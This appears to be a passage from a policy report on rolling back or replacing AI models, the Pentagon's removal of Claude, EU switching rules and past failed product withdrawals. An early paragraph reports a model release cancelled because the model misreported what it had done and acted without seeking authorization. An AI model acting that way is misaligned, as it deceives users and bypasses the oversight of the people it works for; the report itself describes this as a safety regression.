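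A rollback can also improve results. By the same arithmetic, a company that returned from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-4o Mini would lose about 7% of grades and regain 28%. With a more structured prompt, the loss from upgrading to GPT-5 Mini fell from 28% to 11.5%, while the loss from upgrading Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 rose from 4.8% to 11.5%. These percentages come from a single task and won't carry over to claims handling or medicine, but they are good evidence that a company can't assume two versions are interchangeable.

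Researchers have measured such losses in language software since at least 2021. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found the same pattern in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They studied five updates to small open-weight models, all of which raised average accuracy. On one programming test, each updated model failed between 17 and 40 of the problems that the older model had solved, which numbered between 121 and 296. Sheng and Lu also tried a partial rollback, sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

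Newer versions can be less safe too. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it had become worse on deception and seeking authorization, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model did not always tell users the truth about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking.

### A rollback step by step

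1. **Save the configuration.** While a version is in service, the operator stores every part of it with a version number. Lonkar's list for a recovery package includes tool versions, routing settings (which requests go to which model or to staff) and the steps for converting stored data.
2. **Check compatibility.** Before switching, the operator confirms that the old model is still available, that its prompts match the current tools and that it can read current records.
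3. **Run a test set.** The old version processes a fixed set of cases. *AgentDevel* (2026) recommends counting the cases that used to pass and now fail, because an average can hide them.
4. **Shift traffic gradually.** The old version can first run in the background, where staff compare its answers without using them. It then takes a small share of real requests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours.
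5. **Stop on a trigger.** The operator decides in advance which error rate or complaint will end the trial, and who has the authority to end it.

Most of this is advice, including the traffic figures in step 4, and Alenezi's paper adds no new data. Lonkar tested a statistical rule for accepting updates, but only in simulation. When the simulated grader strongly overrated new updates, a rule that used its scores uncorrected accepted a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while a rule that corrected for the grader's bias accepted none. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that gradual release has had little formal study for models whose incoming data is changing.

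*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports measurements from a marketing assistant that a company was developing for internal use. An automatic check approved a release only if it met five targets, such as completing at least 80% of test tasks and passing at least 95% of safety tests. It rejected any release that scored below 70% of a target. Over 38 test runs, it rejected two releases. Both would have passed without the target for citing sources, so the usefulness of such a check depends on what it measures. OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when its tests and a small user trial looked good, but some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

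Expiry adds a difficulty that these papers don't address. In an ordinary release, if a trial fails, everyone goes back to the version already in service. After an expiry date, that version is no longer authorized, so the operator has to finish the trial before the date or have staff ready to do the work.

### What a rollback can't reverse

Restoring a configuration does not reverse what the system has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own information from the changes it has made in the world, because the two need different kinds of repair.

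| Effect | Examples | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | A changed setting, prompt or routing rule | Restore the saved value |
| Can be compensated for | A payment sent by an agent, a booking | Recover the money, or cancel and pay the fee |
| Cannot be undone | Disclosed data, a sent email, a released open-weight model | Warn those affected and limit further harm |

Compensation, an old idea from database design, splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with an action that offsets it if a later step fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this to AI agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorization before an agent does anything that has no offsetting action.

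Irreversible actions may be common. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 115 of them irreversible. They call these labels drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the rest were more severe.

Their experiments on recovery are stronger evidence. When an agent edited a file and a person then edited it too, restoring the saved copy erased the person's work every time. A method that merged the two histories kept the later work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a human to sort out if the edits were on the same line. Deleting a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row that a person had later added. After nine months, a company could have thousands of later changes like these.

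### Legal and security obstacles

The earlier version may no longer be authorized. If both versions received approvals of the same length, the older approval expires first. The authority may also have replaced the old approval when it granted the new one, or ended the new one because of a fault that both versions share. Even a valid approval may cover only the system as the authority assessed it, and an old model with new tools and filters is a different system. The operator should ask which changes the old approval allows before relying on it.

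The earlier model may also be unavailable, since providers often retire hosted models within a year or two. A customer can avoid this only with a private copy or an open-weight model.

Restoring an old version can also bring back security flaws that the company has since fixed. If Anthropic restored Fable 5 exactly as it was on 9 June 2026, it would lose the filter that now blocks the jailbreak that led to that month's shutdown. An operator should normally keep current security fixes and filters, then test the old model with them.

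### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle claims for water damage in homes. The agent reads each claim, looks up the policy, pays claims up to $2,000 and sends larger ones to staff. The current version runs under a trial permission that ends on 1 June. An earlier version, which the insurer last used nine months ago, is separately approved until December.

| Part | What works | What breaks | What to recheck |
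|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider still offers it | It decides some claims differently | Past claims, including those the current version got right |
| Prompts | The saved copy loads | They omit policies introduced since | Answers about each current policy |
| Search index | The old index still opens | It lacks nine months of documents | Whether the agent finds the right policy |
| Payment tool | The bank connection is active | The old version uses an outdated request format | Limits and test payments |
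| Memory | Current claim records are intact | The old version can't read newer notes | That no claim is paid twice and deleted data stays deleted |
| Routing | Large claims still go to staff | Some rules name a team that has closed | Where each type of claim goes |
| Safety filters | Current filters stay on | They may block the old model's valid answers | Known attacks and ordinary claims |

The repairs to the payment tool and prompts could take the system outside its old approval, so the insurer needs an answer from the authority before June. It also needs a longer trial than the 48 hours some engineers suggest. If the insurer receives 200 claims a day and sends 5% to the old version, it sees only 20 results in two days. An error that affects one claim in 50 has about a two-thirds chance of not appearing in those 20. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the insurer needs about 150 claims,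 or 15 days.

Restoring an earlier version does not correct the agent's past decisions, so the insurer has to address those separately. It can reopen a claim that the agent wrongly rejected and pay it with interest, but the customer may already have borrowed money for repairs. It can ask for the return of a mistaken payment, but the recipient may have spent it. If the agent emailed one customer's bank details to another, restoring an earlier version will not make that information private again.

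## What does it cost an organisation to switch to another model?

Replacing the model can be quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, whose software provides Claude on classified US military networks, as saying it is "simple to swap out the models". Most of the cost comes from adapting what an organisation has built around the old model and checking that the new one can do the same work.

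### What an organisation pays for

| Part | What the money buys | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | New prompts, tool connections and output checks | Many workflows, or agents that work in several steps |
| Retesting | Trials on known cases and a review of the errors | High stakes, or few saved test cases |
| Renewed approvals | Security reviews, certificates and legal checks | Regulated or classified work |
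| Parallel running | Two models at once, and staff to compare them | A long trial |
| Retraining | Time for staff to learn the new model's habits | Heavy users with their own workflows |
| Loss of quality | Corrections, delays and repeated work | A weaker substitute |

Most of the engineering work consists of small repairs. If the old model always wrote a date as 2026-06-01 and the new one writes "1 June", a hospital's records software may reject the file. Developers have to find such differences in every workflow the organisation has automated.

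An organisation has to retest even when it switches to a new model from the same supplier. Before the Pentagon approved any new Claude model for operations, its staff and cloud providers tested the model's security and gave it prompts that imitated real tasks, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They compared the model's behaviour with people's behaviour and with baselines for the model.

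An organisation can speed up engineering by hiring more people, but an outside reviewer controls how long approval takes. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Organisations can easily underestimate how much retraining staff will need, because the new model may look just like the old one on screen. Each model tends to make particular mistakes, and experienced users learn where to look for them. Kahn worries that after a switch people will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Staff who have built the most elaborate workflows will have the most to relearn.

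Unlike the other costs of switching, a loss of quality continues after the move is complete. The organisation can also gain from switching, since a newer model may be better or cheaper than the one it replaces.

### How often organisations switch, and how well prompts transfer

In July 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published a survey of about 150 technical leaders at companies building on language models. Over the previous year, 11% had switched providers, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Another venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 chief information officers that year and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier.

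Both firms invest in AI companies, and Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so these figures are weaker evidence than independent research would be. They are also a poor measure of the cost of switching. A company may stay with a provider because leaving is expensive or because it likes the product. A company with five models may use each for a different job, with none ready to replace another.

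Part of the work of switching models is adapting prompts. *PromptBridge*, a 2025 paper, found that a prompt tuned for one model often does substantially worse on a second model than a prompt tuned for the second. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes that developers tune prompts for both models on a small set of tasks, derive a general way of translating from one to the other, and apply it to the rest of their prompts.

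An organisation can't rely on a single prompt style to protect it from losses when it upgrades a model. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a more structured prompt reduced the losses from one upgrade and increased those from another.

Agents are probably harder to move to a new model than single prompts because small differences accumulate across steps. If the new model handles each step of a ten-step task as well as the old one 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, about 18% of tasks would go wrong in at least one step, even though a test of any single step would show few failures.

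### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an insurer runs 40 workflows on one model, and 12 of them are regulated. Each workflow needs 60 hours of engineering at $120 an hour. These figures are all invented.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 40 workflows × 60 hours × $120 | $288,000 |
| Retesting | 12 regulated workflows × $25,000 | $300,000 |
| Parallel running | 2 months × $50,000 | $100,000 |
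| **Total** | | **$688,000** |

The insurer's developers can spend 560 hours a month on the move, so the 2,400 hours of engineering would take about 4.3 months. With Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice, they could finish only 18 workflows before the old model stopped. To finish all 40 in time, the insurer would need more than twice as many developers, and the new ones would first have to learn how the workflows work.

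Six months may be enough, but only if the insurer overlaps the stages. If it finishes the engineering before starting two months of parallel running, the move takes 6.3 months. It should begin with the regulated workflows, which need 720 hours, or about 1.3 months. That leaves more than four and a half months for retesting and approval while the developers work on the rest. If a regulator needs a year to approve the replacement, the insurer will miss the deadline whatever order it does the work in.

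If each workflow took ten hours more than the estimated 60, the switch would cost another $48,000 and take three more weeks. The total leaves out retraining and any loss of quality. If the insurer handles 5,000 claims a month, the new model makes mistakes in one more claim per hundred, and each mistake costs $200 to correct, that adds $10,000 a month for as long as the difference lasts.

An expiry date would cause only part of the $688,000 cost, because providers often retire models within a year or two and the insurer would have to do much of this work regularly anyway. An expiry that coincides with a planned change of model costs much less than one that comes three months after the insurer has finished the last change.

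### The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had to do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic joined Palantir and AWS in November 2024 to bring Claude to networks certified for classified information, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). By July 2025, the company had a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

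That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree, but it refused.

A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

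Days later, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Her memo, which CBS News obtained and described in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same time to stop using the products in their work for the department. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations with "no viable alternative" and a plan to reduce the risk.

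Many civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models much faster. An agency can block a chatbot in an afternoon, but it may find out only afterwards which work has stopped. The General Services Administration suspended the models on its shared AI service on the day of Trump's order, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude just as quickly. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to work out what depended on it.

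### What the military had built on Claude

Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that its main purpose was to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them. The military was using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban.

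Kahn described Claude as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and said it was not connected to weapons. That should have made it easier to remove, since no weapon would stop working without it.

The software built around the model was a bigger obstacle. Maven is Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of its prompts and workflows. One source said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the platform. The company's Maven-related contracts had a potential value of more than $1 billion, so it had the money and a strong reason to do the work.

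Contractors also had to find every use of Claude before they could remove it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that software companies often build on one another's products, so a buyer may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report all uses by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

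The order also passed slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force did not issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. The laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, although it appears to have told some of them earlier. A contractor that first heard of the order in July had less than eight weeks left of the original six months.

The government later narrowed what contractors had to do. Hegseth had first announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department later told a court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. The designation also did not stop them from using Claude as a general tool to write software for the military, though the Department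 of War could forbid that separately.

### Users who did not want to switch

Many users thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One IT contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said staff were obeying because nobody wanted to lose their career over it. Some people had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

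Others delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline.

That expectation made the move more expensive. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. A company that chose the second course had to pay to keep its old prompts and connections working while it built new ones. It could have avoided that expense if its managers had been certain that the order would last.

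### How long recertification would take

Estimates of how long a switch would take varied widely. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran away from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

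Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems. The department finished the move about seven months after the first order, much sooner than Saunders's estimate implied. His figure may have been too high for replacing the model in an otherwise unchanged system. The department may also have shortened its reviews, in which case it saved time by taking on extra risk.

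### What officials and BBC sources said in September

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that the move was "about 90%" complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

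The BBC's sources, mostly anonymous former defence officials and contractors who had worked on the Pentagon's AI projects, gave a different account. According to Genbeta's summary of their evidence, the military used Claude for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran until late September, and Claude was still inside Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries the BBC's own article, also says that Maven's move to other models had only now become necessary.

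The two accounts may describe different parts of Maven. Palantir could have changed the main model by the summer while some units kept older workflows that still used Claude. But Michael said that *all* of the work had moved, so he was wrong if any of those workflows remained. He had a reason to present the move as smooth, and the BBC's sources may not have known the state of every system. Most classified work had probably moved by mid-September, but the date for Maven is uncertain.

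Michael also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. This contradicts the complaints from March, though the models had since changed and he was defending his own decision. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's unclassified AI platform for the lack of agents, email integration and programming access, so the comparison is mostly about the systems. Users who lose a model can blame its replacement for faults in the software around it.

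### How late the removal was

On 5 October, a Pentagon official confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Genbeta noted that nobody had explained why this took more than a month longer than Hegseth allowed. A change to the deadline partly explains the delay. Breaking Defense found that Davies had restarted the 180 days on 2 April with a second memo, which was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

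| Order | Deadline | Time from deadline to confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August | 39 days |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 2 September | 33 days |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 29 September | 6 days |

Use may have ended some days before the official confirmed it, so the department could have met its last deadline. It missed the deadline Hegseth first announced by about a month.

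### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had issued it under two laws. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic could not easily argue that a pause would protect its users, because the customer itself wanted the product removed.

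On 27 August, six months after the first order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the supply chain law. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the final order permanently blocks the measures. But Judge Rita Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so it could continue removing Claude.

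The Washington court ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two to one. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to designate a company that would not allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

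The rulings matter a lot for Anthropic's other business, but neither required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. A regulator that ends a company's permission would be in a weaker position than the Pentagon was, because it would be stopping customers from using a product they still wanted.

### An unusually capable customer

The Pentagon had advantages that few organisations have. It could order its staff and contractors to comply, pay for the work and choose from several companies that wanted the contract. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the move. Claude also kept working throughout, so the department could test replacements while still using it.

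With all of that, the Pentagon needed about seven months. A hospital or a small insurer may depend on one software supplier, which will decide when to support another model and may have hundreds of other customers waiting. The hospital or insurer may also have to wait for a regulator, whereas the Pentagon approved its own systems. Six months is therefore short for an organisation that relies on one model for a lot of critical work, unless it has already prepared a substitute.

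Michael similarly said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Using several models makes losing one less disruptive, but the organisation has to maintain and test prompts for each of them every year. Using several also helps only if each model can handle the others' tasks.

The Pentagon case is better evidence about gradual removal than about a sudden shutdown, because the Pentagon had months to replace AI it had used since 2024. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had a few hours' warning at most, but they had used it for only three days. Neither case shows how an organisation copes when it suddenly loses a model it has used for a long time.

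The confirmation came from one official and covered only the department's own use. It did not establish that every contractor had found Claude in software written by someone else and removed it.

### What the EU's switching rules cover

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, is meant to make it easier to leave a cloud provider. It covers services that give customers on-demand access to shared computing resources over a network. The definition does not mention AI models. It probably includes a model that customers call over the internet, but it does not include a private copy that a hospital runs on its own machines.

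The Act deals mainly with contracts, fees and data:

- A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The transfer must then normally take no more than 30 days.
- If that is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transfer period once.
- During the transfer, the provider must give reasonable help and keep the service going. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve data.
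- Providers can currently charge for switching only what it costs them. From 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it at all, although penalties for ending a fixed contract early are still allowed.

A customer has the right to take its inputs, the service's outputs and the related metadata, which for an AI service should include saved prompts, uploaded documents and conversation logs. These records of past cases are valuable for testing whether a new model handles the same work correctly. The right excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, and therefore the model's parameters. It is less clear whether a customer could demand a version of the model that it had fine-tuned on its own data, and a provider would probably refuse.

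None of this makes a new model behave like the old one. The Act requires only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, to help customers reach "functional equivalence", meaning comparable results from the same inputs. Providers of more complex services have to offer open interfaces and export data in a common format. A shared format lets an insurer send its old prompts to a new model, but the insurer's developers still have to find out which prompts no longer work.

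Engineering and retesting account for $588,000 of the $688,000 in the insurer's invented budget, about 85%, and the Act affects almost none of that. It could reduce some of the remaining $100,000, though a provider can still charge a customer who uses two services in parallel for the cost of moving data out. Some of the Act's duties, including the limit on fees, do not apply to services built mostly to one customer's needs. None of its switching rules apply to a test version that a provider supplies for a limited time, which could include an AI pilot if the system is not yet in real use.

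The duty to keep the service going would not replace an expired authorization either. If an insurer's permission ends on 1 June and its contract requires the full two months' notice, the insurer has to give notice by early March to complete the transfer in time. Its engineers would have to start in January because they have 4.3 months of work to do.

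## Which medicines, foods and devices did regulators fail to withdraw?

Regulators have decades of experience trying to remove medicines, foods and medical devices that people already use. Several of these products stayed on sale for years after a regulator proposed removing them or a legal deadline passed.

### Selling first and proving later

Conditional approval lets a company sell a product while it gathers the evidence that should decide whether the product stays on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a version for medicines, called accelerated approval, since 1992. A company first shows that its drug for a serious condition changes a measurement that probably predicts a benefit, such as blood pressure or tumour size. It can then sell the drug, but must run another trial to confirm that patients feel better or live longer. If that trial fails or never happens,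 the FDA may withdraw the approval.

An accelerated approval has no end date, so it continues unless the FDA acts. The EU's equivalent expires after one year, but a company that applies for renewal in time can keep selling until the European Commission decides. In September 2023, the EU's expert committee first recommended against renewing the authorization for Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The Commission asked the committee to reconsider and did not refuse the renewal until March 2025, so the drug stayed on sale for another 18 months.

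### Midodrine, still unconfirmed after 27 years

Midodrine treats people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up, making them dizzy or faint. The FDA approved it on 6 September 1996 because it raised blood pressure, and required the maker to confirm that patients benefited. By August 2007, no other accelerated approval had gone so long without the required confirmation, according to FDA Law Blog's *Is FDA Poised to Withdraw the First Subpart H Approval?* (2007). The FDA warned Shire, which owned the brand, and the makers of generic copies that it could withdraw all their approvals.

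The FDA proposed withdrawing midodrine three years later, in August 2010, when no confirming studies were expected (Pink Sheet's *FDA Begins Withdrawal For Midodrine* (2010)). It was the first time the agency had proposed withdrawing a drug with accelerated approval. About 100,000 patients had used midodrine the year before, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *FDA Proposes Withdrawal of Low Blood Pressure Drug* (2010).

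Shire initially planned to stop selling its version of midodrine on 30 September, and the FDA planned a special programme to supply existing patients, Formulary Watch reported. But patients and doctors told the agency that the drug worked, and Shire decided to contest the withdrawal. An FDA spokesperson said the agency would "continue to allow access to the drug while the necessary data is collected", according to BioCentury's *ProAmatine midodrine hydrocholride regulatory update*. By 8 September, about three weeks after the proposal, several physicians' organizations were supporting the decision to keep midodrine approved, in a letter posted by the kidney specialists' society ASN (2010).

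According to the medical reference service Skyscape, the FDA then agreed with Shire on two more trials, put the withdrawal on hold in February 2012 and later moved the deadline for results to 31 March 2015. In 2019, the FDA wrote that midodrine's benefit "remains subject to verification", but the same notice allowed it to approve more generic versions (Federal Register's *Determination That PROAMATINE (Midodrine Hydrochloride) Tablets* (2019)). Shire had stopped selling the brand by then, which left little commercial reason to pay for another trial, since a good result would help every generic maker equally. Midodrine was still on the FDA's list of unconfirmed approvals in April 2024.

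### Makena and its failed trial

Makena's makers did finish their confirmatory trial, but it failed. The drug was a weekly injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a small study. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. About 11% of the women gave birth before 35 weeks, whether they had received Makena or a placebo.

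The early approval had made this trial harder to run and to interpret. American women could already get Makena from their doctors, so few wanted to risk a placebo. Most participants came from other countries, mainly Russia and Ukraine, which let the maker argue that they had been at lower risk than its American patients.

In October 2019, the FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven in favour of withdrawing Makena. The agency proposed this a year later, arguing that accelerated approval would otherwise become a lower standard of proof. AMAG, which then owned the drug, opposed withdrawal and offered to study patients' records and possibly run another placebo trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*. The next owner, Covis, defended the drug at a public hearing in October 2022, where the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping it on the market.

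The FDA made its final decision to withdraw the pre-term birth drug Makena on 6 April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). It had never before forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. Fortune (2023) reported that in earlier cases, companies had given up once they knew an order was coming.

After four years of waiting, the approvals of Makena and eight generic applications ended on the day of the FDA's decision (FDA, 2023). In March, Covis had offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily, with a wind-down period so that women already receiving injections could finish the course, but the FDA refused. Covis (2023) pointed out that patients were losing the only approved treatment. FDA staff had concluded that without a confirmed benefit, there was no reason to accept side effects such as blood clots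 and depression.

### Saccharin and the temporary block

The FDA had little choice but to try to ban the artificial sweetener saccharin after a Canadian study found tumours in rats fed it, because US law barred any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. But when the agency announced the ban in March 1977, saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and tens of millions of people used it. According to American Heritage, opponents noted that the rats had eaten the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day. In April, the agency offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared food and drinks.

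U.S. Congress' *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) blocked the government from restricting saccharin for 18 months and required warning labels and more research. The block expired in May 1979, and Congress did not restore it until June 1980 (U.S. Congress (1980)). The FDA could have tried to finish the ban during those 13 months, but it did not. Congress kept extending the block, and in 1985 it moved the end date to May 1987 (U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-46* (1985)).

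In 1991 the FDA dropped its proposal to ban saccharin. Later research indicated that the rats had developed tumours through a process that does not occur in people, and Congress abolished the warning label in 2000, as Food Engineering reported. So the public was right to resist this ban. Congress had also used the extra time to order research, although it kept renewing its block on the ban long after the original 18 months.

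### Electronic cigarettes sold without authorization

In August 2016, an FDA rule made it illegal to sell new e-cigarettes without authorization. Many products were already in shops, so the agency promised not to act against them for two to three years. In 2017, it extended this period to August 2022, but a federal court in Maryland struck down the extension in 2019, according to the Fifth Circuit appeals court (2025). Makers then had to apply by 9 September 2020, and those that did could keep selling for one more year.

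The FDA has received more than six million e-cigarette applications, according to Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA’s E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026). By June 2026, it had authorized 45 products, while more than 6,000 were on sale without authorization (Ali, Mahoney and colleagues, *E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States*, 2026).

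*Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) found that unauthorized products made up 69.4% of e-cigarette spending that month in the shops it covered. It counted a product as authorized if it closely resembled one on the FDA's list, because makers may change their labels. Counting only exact matches would raise the unauthorized share to 77.5%. The data exclude vape shops and websites. *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal*, from the campaign group Truth Initiative, gives an earlier figure of 86%, but it used a different method, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show that the unauthorized share fell.

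The FDA has said that many young people moved to disposable e-cigarettes after it acted against cartridges in the same flavours, such as Juul's. Nearly all disposables on sale in December 2025 were unauthorized.

Some states have published lists of products that shops may sell. Ali and colleagues compared three of these states with a weighted mix of states without lists and found no overall effect on sales in Alabama or Oklahoma. In Louisiana, sales were 63% lower than expected in July 2024 but had fully recovered by April 2025, even though shops still stocked about half as many different products as expected. Some sales had moved to a menthol cartridge from a large tobacco company that also lacked FDA authorization. None of the three states could independently check what manufacturers told it about their applications.

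In May 2026, the FDA stopped treating many of these products as an enforcement priority. FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) says that they are still illegal but that the agency lacks the resources to pursue them all. The agency generally will not act against a product whose application has passed an initial check and is still pending, and it will publish a list of such products. To qualify, a flavoured e-cigarette's application must also contain enough data to judge the product's effect on public health.

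Health groups sued the FDA in July, arguing that its policy could keep thousands of unauthorized vaping products on sale indefinitely (Reuters, *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products*, 2026). One e-liquid maker wants to defend the policy because its products could be forced off the shelves without it (Law360, *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*). The tobacco company Altria sued the FDA in September over its slow reviews, which by law should take 180 days (Altria, 2026).

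The FDA's refusals have not always been final either. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the agency's refusals of several companies' flavoured e-cigarette products in *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA*. The FDA had required evidence that flavoured e-cigarettes help adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones do. The judges held that this requirement was a general rule, which the FDA should have opened to public comment first. One of the companies, NicQuid, applied in 2020 and still has no valid decision.

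### The EU's queue for new device certificates

EU medical device certificates are the closest match for those in the AI Act, because notified bodies issue both and both expire. A 2017 regulation tightened the rules for devices and set May 2024 as the latest expiry date for most certificates issued under the older rules. To keep selling a device after that, its maker needed a new certificate.

In October 2022, notified bodies reported receiving 8,120 applications and issuing 1,990 new certificates. At that pace, they expected to issue about 7,000 by the deadline, when more than 20,000 old certificates would have expired. The gap was far too large to be explained by makers' decisions to drop some products or by the lack of a one-to-one match between old and new certificates. Too few notified bodies had qualified under the new rules, reviews were slow, and many makers had not applied.

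The Commission argued that hospitals could run out of devices, including some with no alternative. Lawmakers agreed and in March 2023 extended the old certificates to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, a maker had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by 26 September. The maker could not significantly change the device's design or purpose, and the device could not pose an unacceptable risk.

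The old expiry date therefore became the deadline for applying for a new certificate. This was a sensible way to separate makers that intended to comply from those that did not. But companies that had paid for new certificates on time gained little from it, and patients kept relying on devices that nobody had assessed under the stricter rules. In December 2025, the Commission went further by proposing to replace the five-year limit on device certificates with periodic reviews.

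The AI Act could create a similar queue. If many companies get their first certificates shortly before the high-risk duties begin, many of those certificates will expire at about the same time.

### Two more orderly exits

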